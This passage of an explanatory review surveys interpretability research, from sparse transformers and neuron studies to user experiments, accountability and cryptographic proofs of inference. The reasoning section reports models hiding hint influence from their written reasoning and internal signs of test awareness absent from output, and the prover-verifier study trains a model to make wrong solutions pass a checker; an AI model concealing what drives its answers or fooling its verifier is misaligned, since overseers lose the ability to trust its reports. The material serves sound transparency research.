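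Prototype networks compare parts of an image with stored examples. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, 2019) describes ProtoPNet, which keeps ten image patches for each bird species. For a new photograph, it finds the part most similar to each stored patch, scores the similarity, and adds up the weighted scores for each species. A person can see that the network classified a bird as a cardinal because its crest resembled one in a stored patch. ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes. Adding up the outputs of several prototype networks raised accuracy to 84.8%, but also gave people more comparisons to read.

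The network also learns what counts as similar. Two patches might match because of their shape, their colour or some texture that people barely notice, and the display doesn't show which. KernelICL has the same limitation on tabular data.

### Language models with few connections

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Each connection in the network has a weight that sets its strength. In an ordinary, or "dense", model, almost every weight is nonzero, so many units influence each one, and tracing a single result soon involves most of the network.

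In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. The number they kept started at all of the weights and gradually fell. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

The researchers then measured how much of a model each of 20 simple tasks needed. In one task, the model must choose whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. The measurement had four steps:

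1. Switch off some units by freezing each at its average value, so that it no longer carries information about the current text.
2. Search for the smallest set of units that still performs the task with a loss of 0.15, which roughly means giving the right answer a probability of 86%.
3. Count the nonzero weights that connect the remaining units. The units and their connections are called a circuit.
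4. Average the counts over all tasks, using the geometric mean so that one huge circuit does not dominate.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a third component copies that type to the end of the text. The model could still do a task when Gao and colleagues froze everything outside the circuit for it, but did much worse when they removed only the circuit.

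Another circuit, for closing brackets in lists, estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. As with asthma in the pneumonia data, examining how a model works led people to an error that an ordinary accuracy test could easily have missed.

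Even for tiny tasks, the researchers spent about a day explaining each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. The parts of the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts that the researchers left out of their description had another 1,217. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit's small size is only a proxy for whether people understand it.

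For a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller, and so easier to interpret, but made the predictions worse. Larger models could improve on both, because if the number of nonzero weights stays the same as a model grows, each unit has fewer connections and there are more possible connections to select from during training. However, the researchers could not yet keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while the largest language models have trillions of weights.

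The improvement also does not account for computation. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. If a dense model cost $10 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion at that rate. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but doubt that sparse models will ever be as efficient as dense ones. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore have to accept a much less capable model to get this kind of interpretability.

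Later work strengthens the case that the money spent on sparse models makes them easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether people can explain single weights in the OpenAI coding model and others. They could explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights, far more than in dense models. Weights of zero need no explanation, so most of a sparse model is interpretable in this narrow sense.

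Gao and colleagues also tried to gain interpretability without giving up the dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the internal numbers of the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. A second test, on colons at the ends of lines, had a weaker effect. If the method worked on harder tasks, a company could keep its efficient dense model and study the more readable sparse one, but the sparse model would then be a post-hoc explanation and might differ from the dense model.

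### Concept-based language models and substitute features

Guide Labs, an American start-up, used a cheaper design for Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters that it released in February 2026. The model passes its internal numbers through about 33,000 concepts that the company named in advance and roughly 100,000 more that the model learned in training, plus a remainder for whatever the concepts miss. Each concept adds a known amount to the score of each possible next token, much as each curve adds to the score in a GAM. Guide Labs trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens and reported results comparable to those of models trained on two to seven times as much text.

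That suggests a far smaller loss of performance than Gao and colleagues found, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of interpretability, because the models differ in their data as well as their design. Steerling-8B also explains less, because its concepts account only for the final step from internal numbers to words. A large neural network still determines which concepts are active, as in the image models with a concept bottleneck.

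Researchers can also add readable features to a finished model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a long learned list, many of which people can name. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warned that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually left the model predicting text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, broadly agreed but replied that it is difficult to convert the drop in performance into computing power.

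A company can avoid the loss in performance by running the original model and using the autoencoder only to inspect it. However, the inspection may miss the parts of the model's behaviour that the autoencoder failed to reproduce.

### Are ordinary networks already readable?

Researchers use sparse training and autoencoders because they believe that neurons in dense networks often mix unrelated concepts. For example, a well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers explain such neurons by superposition, which means that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If they are right, examining neurons one by one will reveal little.

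In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped build the case for superposition, argued that the field had misread this evidence. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the famous neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer had been easy to interpret before, and 99% to 100% were after retraining. Engineers had devised those improvements to help deep layers learn, so in this case changes that improved learning also made the network easier to interpret.

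Facebook AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* had earlier suggested the opposite. It concerned neurons that respond mainly to one class of image, such as Labradors. The two findings may be compatible, because a neuron that detects V shapes is interpretable without being tied to one class. A developer who forces every neuron to represent a single class could lose accuracy that they could have kept by spending more time interpreting the neurons.

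Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's output, and each side is counted separately. These figures depend on what counts as one job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata treats that as one job that has grown, but a stricter judge could count two. Cammarata calls such numbers a broad pointer.

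Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in an Anthropic programme, studied what neurons do rather than what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model was active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Bible. In both cases it made the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap also usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact.

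*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire study, tested how well short descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks, or "experts". A second model, given only a neuron's description, distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text rarely resembles the subject of the description. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with simulated ones, which repaired 73% of the damage they judged repairable.

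Tigges and colleagues also found that few activations matter for any one token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. By contrast, Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), had found that a neuron's highest activations accounted for a very small part of its effect, and that weaker ones often came from quite different inputs. The findings may differ partly because of the cutoff for a strong activation. Tigges and colleagues count roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's values as strong, which includes many more than its few most extreme examples.

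*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose with model size in all four families of dense models, though only 1.4-fold in one. At one second per neuron, a person would need 79 hours to read the neurons that the largest Gemma model needed for a single token.

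As with Breiman's random forests, understanding the parts of a model is not enough to understand the whole. Even if Cammarata is right about almost every neuron, the whole model remains a black box to a loan officer. The finding is more useful to specialists, who can search for the few neurons relevant to a question and use software to analyze the rest.

Other researchers are more doubtful. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Nanda finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because labelling a neuron does little to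 explain how hundreds of thousands of neurons produce an answer together.

Labels can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, because of faulty statistics, found "brain activity" that appeared to track emotions. Many interpretability methods, including autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. The neuron studies partly do this by checking whether a description predicts new cases, which is better evidence than plausibility alone.

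Even if having readable neurons doesn't reduce a model's performance, people who use them for a particular task may lose some accuracy compared with less readable tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For changing a model's behaviour, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

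### Training for answers that people can check

A person who cannot understand how a model works may still be able to check its answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school maths problems that are easier to check. They trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to judge whether the solutions were correct. They rewarded the prover in one role for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and in another role for wrong solutions that it rated highly. They then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

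Over the rounds, people with little time became better at judging the honest solutions. But the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained only for correct answers. If training for correctness alone would have raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, for example, the prover would have reached about 70%. However, people made nearly twice as many mistakes when they judged solutions from the model trained only for correctness.

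School maths suits this method because every problem has a known answer, which the researchers used to decide the rewards. A bank does not know for years whether a borrower will repay, and even then a default does not prove that the assessment was wrong. The bank could train a model to write clear, checkable summaries of payslips, but training it to write checkable assessments of creditworthiness would be much harder.

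### Does written reasoning explain an answer?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which generally makes them more accurate on hard problems. In this case, a kind of transparency seems to come with better performance. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, the reasoning is written before the answer, and the model uses it as input. It is a faithful explanation only if it includes what determined the answer.

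Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had evidently caused the change, so faithful reasoning should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The test covers only influences that researchers can insert and remove, and both models are now old.

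Newer methods examine a model's internal activity for information missing from its text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to identify the concepts a model is ready to put into words. They found intermediate reasoning steps that never appeared in the output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe its internal numbers in words and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. In Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases in which the internal numbers indicated that the model was being tested, although its text did not mention this. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful descriptions, they checked these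 cases with independent methods.

These results show that written reasoning can be incomplete, but it can still be useful. A loan officer who reads that a model treated a bonus as regular income can check the payslip and correct the mistake. However, the officer cannot conclude that the applicant's name or address did not affect the decision just because the text does not mention them.

Explanations can even reveal unequal treatment that the decisions don't show. *FairStress*, a test released by the research institute Ai2 in October 2026, examines how language models explain and defend decisions about people, as well as the decisions themselves. The explanations differed between demographic groups even where the final choices appeared fair. A bank that compared only approval rates would miss such differences in the letters it sends to applicants.

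## Do people understand simpler models better?

Experiments only partly support the idea that people understand simpler models better. People can predict a small model's output better if they can see how it works, but they do not reliably notice more of its mistakes, and in some experiments they corrected those mistakes less. Charts such as DARPA's, which give each type of model a fixed place between accurate and understandable, also don't account for how understanding varies from person to person.

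### How people rate different models

Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, asked medical students to rate five types of model. One group of 100 saw predictions of heart disease based on tables of patient data, and another of 101 saw predictions of brain tumours based on scans. The students rated each model as an explanation from 1 to 7. All the models except the neural network came with a picture of how they reached particular predictions. The neural network has no built-in way to show this.

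| Model | Median rating, heart disease | Median rating, brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6 | 4 |
| Random forest | 5 | 4 |
| Linear regression | 4 | 3 |
| Support vector machine | 3.5 | 3 |
| Deep neural network | 2 | 2 |

The students rated the random forest higher than linear regression, although the usual chart puts linear regression at the understandable end and random forests near the opaque end. Herm and colleagues found three groups instead of a smooth curve: the two tree-based models, then linear regression and the support vector machine, then the neural network. In an earlier study with four datasets, *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!*, Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) also found that the trade-off was "much less gradual" than the charts suggest and varied by application.

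The random forest probably got its rating because of the picture. The forest had 100 trees, and the students did not see all of them. A black-box model can therefore look understandable if people see only a readable part of it.

In a second experiment, 98 medical students rated different ways of explaining the neural network's predictions on the brain scans. Without an explanation, the median rating was again 2. It rose to 6 when the students saw which area of the scan had influenced the prediction, or saw similar scans and the network's predictions for them. A general picture of what the network looks for scored only 3. With either of the two higher-rated post-hoc explanations, the lowest-rated model scored higher than the decision tree had on the same scans, though with different students. But Herm and colleagues measured only impressions, as they acknowledge, and a student may like an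 explanation without understanding the model.

### Predicting what a model will do

A stricter test is whether people can predict a model's output. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to two public policy systems. One predicts which students will fail their final year, so that schools can offer tutoring. The other predicts which houses are worth at least $645,000, so that tax assessors can decide which to inspect. For each system, the study recruited 168 people who worked in the relevant field, schools or real estate.

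Every participant used one black box and one interpretable model. The black box was a random forest, shown either alone or with SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. The interpretable model was either a linear regression, shown as a formula, or a decision tree, shown as a diagram. All participants also learned which inputs mattered most to the model overall. They then predicted the model's output for one student or house and named its most important input.

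Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between black-box and interpretable models on either task. They concluded that accuracy and explainability do not trade off directly, and that interpretable models have no inherent advantage.

The experiment supports the second conclusion only weakly. With 160 answers per type of model in each field, the margin of error for a difference is around ten percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage. Participants may also have relied on common sense. Someone who works in a school can often guess which students a model will predict to fail, without knowing anything about the model. This could explain why the school staff predicted best when they saw the random forest with no SHAP explanation. The school study also involved little trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, since the random forest was no more accurate than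 the linear regression.

Bell and colleagues attribute their result partly to confusion. Of the 77 school staff who saw the linear regression, 41 said it confused them, compared with 14 of the 69 who saw the random forest alone. Confused participants generally predicted badly, while the others benefited from the extra information. Many participants also misread the decision trees, choosing the input at the top of the diagram as the most important although the list they had received showed otherwise.

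*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein et al., 2018) isolated the effect of showing people how a model works. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the weight on each input, and others saw only which inputs the model used. The researchers made sure the two models gave the same predictions for the apartments they compared, so only the presentation differed.

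People who saw the two-input model with its weights predicted its output better than anyone else. Showing all eight weights of the larger model did not help, and a later analysis found that people who saw them predicted the output worse than the other groups did. So people understood the model better only when it was small and they could see how it worked.

The form of an explanation can matter more than small differences in its size. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. They explained the network with a set of weights, a small decision tree, or a mixture of the two. On the mushroom data, participants who could see the tree were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for those who could see the weights.

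On the wine data, accuracy with the tree fell from 74.8% to 63.9% when people had to work from memory. People who had learned the weights were right 72.3% of the time from memory. Bin Rawshan and colleagues think this is partly because weights suit the wine data, where the relationships are closer to linear than in the mushroom data. Using six weights instead of three, or a three-level tree instead of a two-level one, made no significant difference.

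These figures probably overstate how well the general public would do. The study excluded another 300 people, almost half of those who tried to join, because they failed a simple comprehension test.

### Why people miss a model's mistakes

A loan officer also needs to recognise when a model is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with an unusual apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and predicted $1.5 million, which was far too high.

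The researchers expected people who could see the weights to notice the problem, but those people stayed closer to the model's price than people who saw a black box. The average estimate was $1.48 million with the visible two-input model. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing its weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, seeing the weights again made participants worse at correcting the model, except when a message warned them that the apartment was unusual.

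These results suggest that extra information distracts people. Someone studying the weights has less attention left for the three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people had also just guessed what the model would predict, and may have stuck too closely to that number. But participants in the fourth experiment didn't make that guess, so this cannot be the whole explanation. If distraction is the main cause, a bank could ask its officers to assess an application before they see the model, or could flag unusual applications.

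An explanation can also make people rely more on a system whether or not its output is right. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found this effect. A reason such as "three bathrooms add $1,050,000" can make even an absurd price seem justified. But in the apartment experiments, visible weights did not make people follow the model significantly more on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped them. Baer and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance. This may happen when an explanation makes an answer easier to check, as in OpenAI's experiment with language models and school maths.

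### When explanations are wrong or disagree

People can fully understand an explanation and still be misled if it does not match the model. Baer and colleagues tested how much such mismatches matter in a study of 200 people, using a simulated AI that sorted curves into two classes. Each curve's class depended on whether it contained a particular peak or valley, hidden among random bumps. A coloured band supposedly marked the part of the curve the AI had used, but in some versions the researchers shifted the band so that it only partly covered the correct part. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

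| Share of the band in the right place | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so an explanation that was 70% correct was almost useless. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Even when the band was exactly right, some participants did very well while others did little better than chance. Participants could not rely on common sense here, unlike those in Bell and colleagues' school study.

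Outside such experiments, people usually cannot tell how correct a post-hoc explanation is. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) warns that manipulated inputs can make methods such as LIME and SHAP produce misleading explanations. Different methods can also explain the same output differently.

Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone with missed payments or high debts, and an applicant has both. One method might measure the importance of each fact by removing it and checking whether the decision changes. Removing either one alone still leads to a refusal, so both get an importance of zero.

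SHAP instead adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes. Whichever fact comes first turns an approval into a refusal, which counts as 1, and the other then changes nothing. Each fact comes first in half of the orders, so its importance is

½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. An applicant told only that each fact had zero importance would be badly misled. Anyone who can read the model's rule does not need either number.

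Interpretable models avoid this problem, but equally accurate ones can still lead to different conclusions about the world. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* compares GAMs trained to predict reoffending from data on 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. Race strongly affected the predicted risk in one model but had almost no effect in another of similar accuracy. The models also differed on whether a longer stay meant a higher risk.

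Each set of curves described its own model exactly. The models could differ because several inputs carry overlapping information. A model that ignores race can still pick up much of its effect from related inputs, such as postcode, so a flat curve for race doesn't prove that a model treats racial groups alike. A version of the EBM that concentrated on fewer inputs showed little effect of race. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than the ordinary EBM's on average, but about 6% higher for Asian defendants. The 6% figure is uncertain because there were only 31 Asian defendants.

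### What experts can check

Rudin's supporters can accept that many people misread formulas and diagrams but still argue that an exact explanation is valuable because experts can audit it. A scorecard may confuse most applicants, but a statistician can read all of it and find out exactly why the bank refused someone. Applicants would benefit from such an audit even if they never saw the scorecard.

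A medical example in the GAM study supports this reply. An EBM trained on intensive-care data showed a sudden drop in the risk of death where a measure of patients' blood oxygen was exactly 332. Hospitals often do not take this measurement for healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. An expert who saw the drop could trace it to the missing data. A GAM built from smooth curves could not represent the drop, and it underestimated the risk for patients with nearby values.

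Like the asthma case, this example shows that an exact explanation can expose a problem, but does not show how often experts would find one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists overtrusted and misused tools for GAMs and SHAP. Auditors should therefore compare several equally accurate models before drawing conclusions about the data.

The reply justifies using interpretable models when someone will audit them, but it does not support the broader claim that such models help everyone who uses them. Herm and colleagues similarly distinguish between experts, who need to analyse how a model works, and end users, who need to understand a particular prediction.

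### Choosing a measure of understanding

Ratings are useful for choosing how to present an explanation. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) trained random forests on five inputs, chosen either for usefulness alone or for being both useful and easy to understand. A fixed template then turned SHAP values into sentences. In direct comparisons, people preferred the explanations with easier inputs more often than chance, and using those inputs reduced accuracy only slightly. But when people rated each explanation separately, the difference was not significant.

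Ratings are a poor way to find misleading explanations. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings were related to how well they predicted the AI only when the explanations were fully correct. A bank that relied on customer satisfaction could therefore miss explanations that were wrong.

Asking people to predict a model's output is a better test for those who need to anticipate it, such as a broker who advises clients on where to apply. The test should include cases where common sense gives the wrong answer. Even then, people may predict correctly without being able to say how the model works. In Baer and colleagues' study, only 14 of the 51 people who saw fully correct explanations could describe the pattern the AI used. Across the whole study, some people who predicted well described the wrong pattern.

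An applicant refused by a bank often wants to know what to change. Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked people to alter one input so that the neural network would change its answer. On the wine data, people who had learned from weights succeeded 43.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% for those who had learned from a decision tree. Both rates are low, so the bank should work out a change that would lead to approval and tell the applicant, instead of sending a formula or diagram.

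The best measure of loan officers' understanding is how often they correct the model when it is wrong and accept its output when it is right. The test needs some unusual applications and a comparison group that sees the output without an explanation. To test auditors, a bank could put known faults into a model or its data, such as missing values filled with an average, and count how many the auditors find in the time they normally have.

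## Does accountability require transparency?

Accountability requires somebody outside an organisation to have enough information to judge its conduct. That person may not need to see how the organisation's AI system works inside, and the information need not be public. How much information is enough depends on the question. A court can count a bank's decisions to find out whether it refused women more often than men. To find out why, the court will probably need access to the model and to the people who built it.

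### What each step of accountability needs

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens calls the party that must account for itself the actor and the body it answers to the forum. A bank, for example, is an actor, and its supervisor is a forum. The actor first explains itself, then the forum asks questions and passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In an earlier handbook chapter (2005), Bovens writes that actors usually start by providing data about how they performed their tasks, about outcomes or about procedures. They often add justifications after something has gone wrong.

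For a loan model, the steps might need the following:

| Step | What the supervisor needs |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Records of decisions, later repayments and tests, and the bank's reasons for choosing the model |
| Questions | Answers that the bank did not prepare in advance, for example from the supervisor's own test cases |
| Judgement | A standard to judge by, and evidence that the records match what the bank did |
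| Consequences | Evidence of who chose the model and who could have stopped it |

Most of this is information about the bank, and the supervisor could use it without understanding the model. The supervisor's questions are the hardest part to prepare for, because nobody knows in advance what they will be. If the supervisor asks why the model refused a particular group, outcome records will not be enough.

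Bovens also allows for many kinds of forum, from a single person or agency to the general public. A bank that shows everything to its supervisor and nothing to anyone else can therefore still be accountable to the supervisor. Refused applicants gain from this only if the supervisor acts on their behalf.

### Why a view inside is not enough

*Seeing without Knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limits of transparency as a route to accountability. Disclosure changes little if the people who receive it have no power to act on it. An organisation can hide the important facts in a mass of documents. People can look at code without understanding it, and a system may change before they finish reading it.

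They propose looking across a system instead of inside it, at all the people, institutions and software that together produce a result. A loan refusal may depend on a credit bureau's data, the bank's model, the cutoff that a manager chose and an officer's final decision. Someone who studied only the model could miss that it ranked applicants well but the manager had set the cutoff too high.

The article is a conceptual argument and does not measure how often transparency fails. But the apartment-price experiments support part of it, since people who could see a model's weights were sometimes worse at correcting an absurd price. The argument is a reason not to rely on transparency alone, but it does not justify withholding information from a supervisor with the power to act.

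### Proving that a bank followed its rule without publishing it

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, argue that disclosure is often unnecessary as well as insufficient. They were concerned that an organisation could claim to apply one rule to everybody while making secret exceptions, or could change the rule after a complaint. Publishing the source code would not settle the matter, because an applicant cannot tell whether the bank actually ran the published code. Their solution uses cryptography, and in a bank it would work roughly as follows:

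1. The bank fixes its lending rule and publishes a commitment to it. This is a short string c = H(rule, r), where r is a secret random number and H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.
2. When somebody applies, the bank makes a second commitment, to that applicant's data.
3. The bank runs the rule and tells the applicant the result.
4. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of data that lets anyone verify that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives that result. The proof reveals nothing else about the rule or the data.
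5. If a dispute reaches court, the judge can order the bank to hand over the rule and r. The court recomputes c and sees whether it matches the published string.

The bank cannot swap the rule later, because finding a second rule that gives the same c is also practically impossible. Without the random number, a competitor could discover the bank's rule by guessing likely rules, computing H for each and comparing the results with the published string.

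Some decisions involve chance, such as the US visa lottery, an example Kroll and colleagues use. The agency running the lottery has to generate its random numbers in a way that stops it from trying several draws and keeping the one it prefers. It can commit to a secret number in advance and combine it with one that outsiders generate later.

These proofs show that the bank applied the same rule to everyone, but the rule could be unfair or inaccurate. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an organisation can also prove some properties of a secret rule, for example that it does not use an applicant's race. The rule might still use related inputs such as postcode. A proof also cannot show that the applicant's data were correct, so applicants would need to see and check their own data.

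The method now works on a large language model, but it is slow. When a customer sends a question to an AI company, the company or a middleman could secretly have a cheaper model answer it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to one model and then prove that a given reply came from it. The developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds.

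Producing the proofs takes most of the computation. Pogorelec puts the overhead at about 72 times the computation of an ordinary reply, and about 94 times under the heaviest load. If a summary of a loan file cost one cent to generate, the version with a proof would cost around 72 cents. A bank could afford that for a mortgage, but a company answering millions of free questions could not.

FlashProve also shows that a proof system itself needs checking. The team used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to prove that a reference version of the checker accepts only what the theory allows. But they do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so a person must compare them by hand.

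### What outside testing misses

Proofs of this kind show a supervisor that the bank followed its rule. The supervisor has to test the rule to find out whether it is good. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testing from outside misses too much. With black-box access, auditors can only choose inputs and look at outputs. White-box access lets them examine and alter the model's internal numbers. The paper also describes outside-the-box access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

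Outside tests can easily miss rare faults. Suppose a loan model fails badly on one application in 10,000. An auditor who tries 1,000 random applications has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and would need to try about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. With access to the model's internals, the auditor can calculate which changes to an application push the result furthest towards a failure, and search in that direction.

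Documentation can matter as much to an auditor as access to a model's internals. In the pneumonia case, an outside auditor could have discovered that asthma lowered the predicted risk by changing that one entry and rerunning the model. But the auditor would have had to think of testing asthma, and then to know how hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma to realise why the pattern was dangerous.

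Deeper access does not guarantee a good audit. Tools for reading large networks are still unreliable, and each extra person with access to a model's weights could leak them. Casper and colleagues propose reducing this risk with secure remote access, on-site work and legal agreements. These arrangements would give auditors the access they need while keeping the model from the public, which matters because openness has drawbacks besides any loss of accuracy.

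### What transparency can cost

Explanations can expose the people whose data trained a model. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the data came from patients at a cancer clinic, a successful attack can reveal that the person was a patient there. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether such attacks become easier when the attacker can see explanations of how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input. A model's output is often less sensitive to such changes for cases it was trained on, so the explanations can help identify those cases. In their experiments, these explanations leaked significant information about individual training records.

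Cresswell describes similar attacks on LIME, whose local approximation depends on whether the person's record was in the training data. Noise can protect the records, but it makes explanations less faithful. If the bank adds noise to the explanation itself, an applicant who asks twice about the same refusal will get two different answers, which are of little help in challenging it.

Explanations can also give away trade secrets. Suppose a bank's model is a weighted sum of 20 inputs plus a constant. A competitor who sees only scores needs 21 well-chosen applications to work out the weights and the constant, but a single explanation that lists the exact weights reveals all 20 of them. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) studied the harder case of neural networks in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. They proved that the number of explanations an attacker needs to reconstruct a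 simple two-layer network does not grow with the number of inputs. In their experiments, attacks that used explanations needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than attacks that used predictions alone. This risk does not apply to a lender that already publishes its whole scorecard, but a lender that keeps its formula private may ask a court to protect it.

The third drawback of transparency is that people can game a system when they know its rules. Colombia's government used a poverty score to decide which households could join social programmes. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that when local officials received the scoring formula, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the cutoff. The break was larger where elections for mayor were more competitive, which suggests that much of the manipulation was done by officials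 rather than by families adjusting their own answers.

People being scored can also game the score, but publishing a rule does harm only if they can change an input without changing the outcome the rule is meant to predict. A loan applicant who learns that missed payments count heavily and starts paying on time has become a better borrower, while one who gets a landline after learning that the model favours people who have one has not. Designers can partly plan for this. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment in Kenya in which rules built to withstand manipulation worked better than standard ones.

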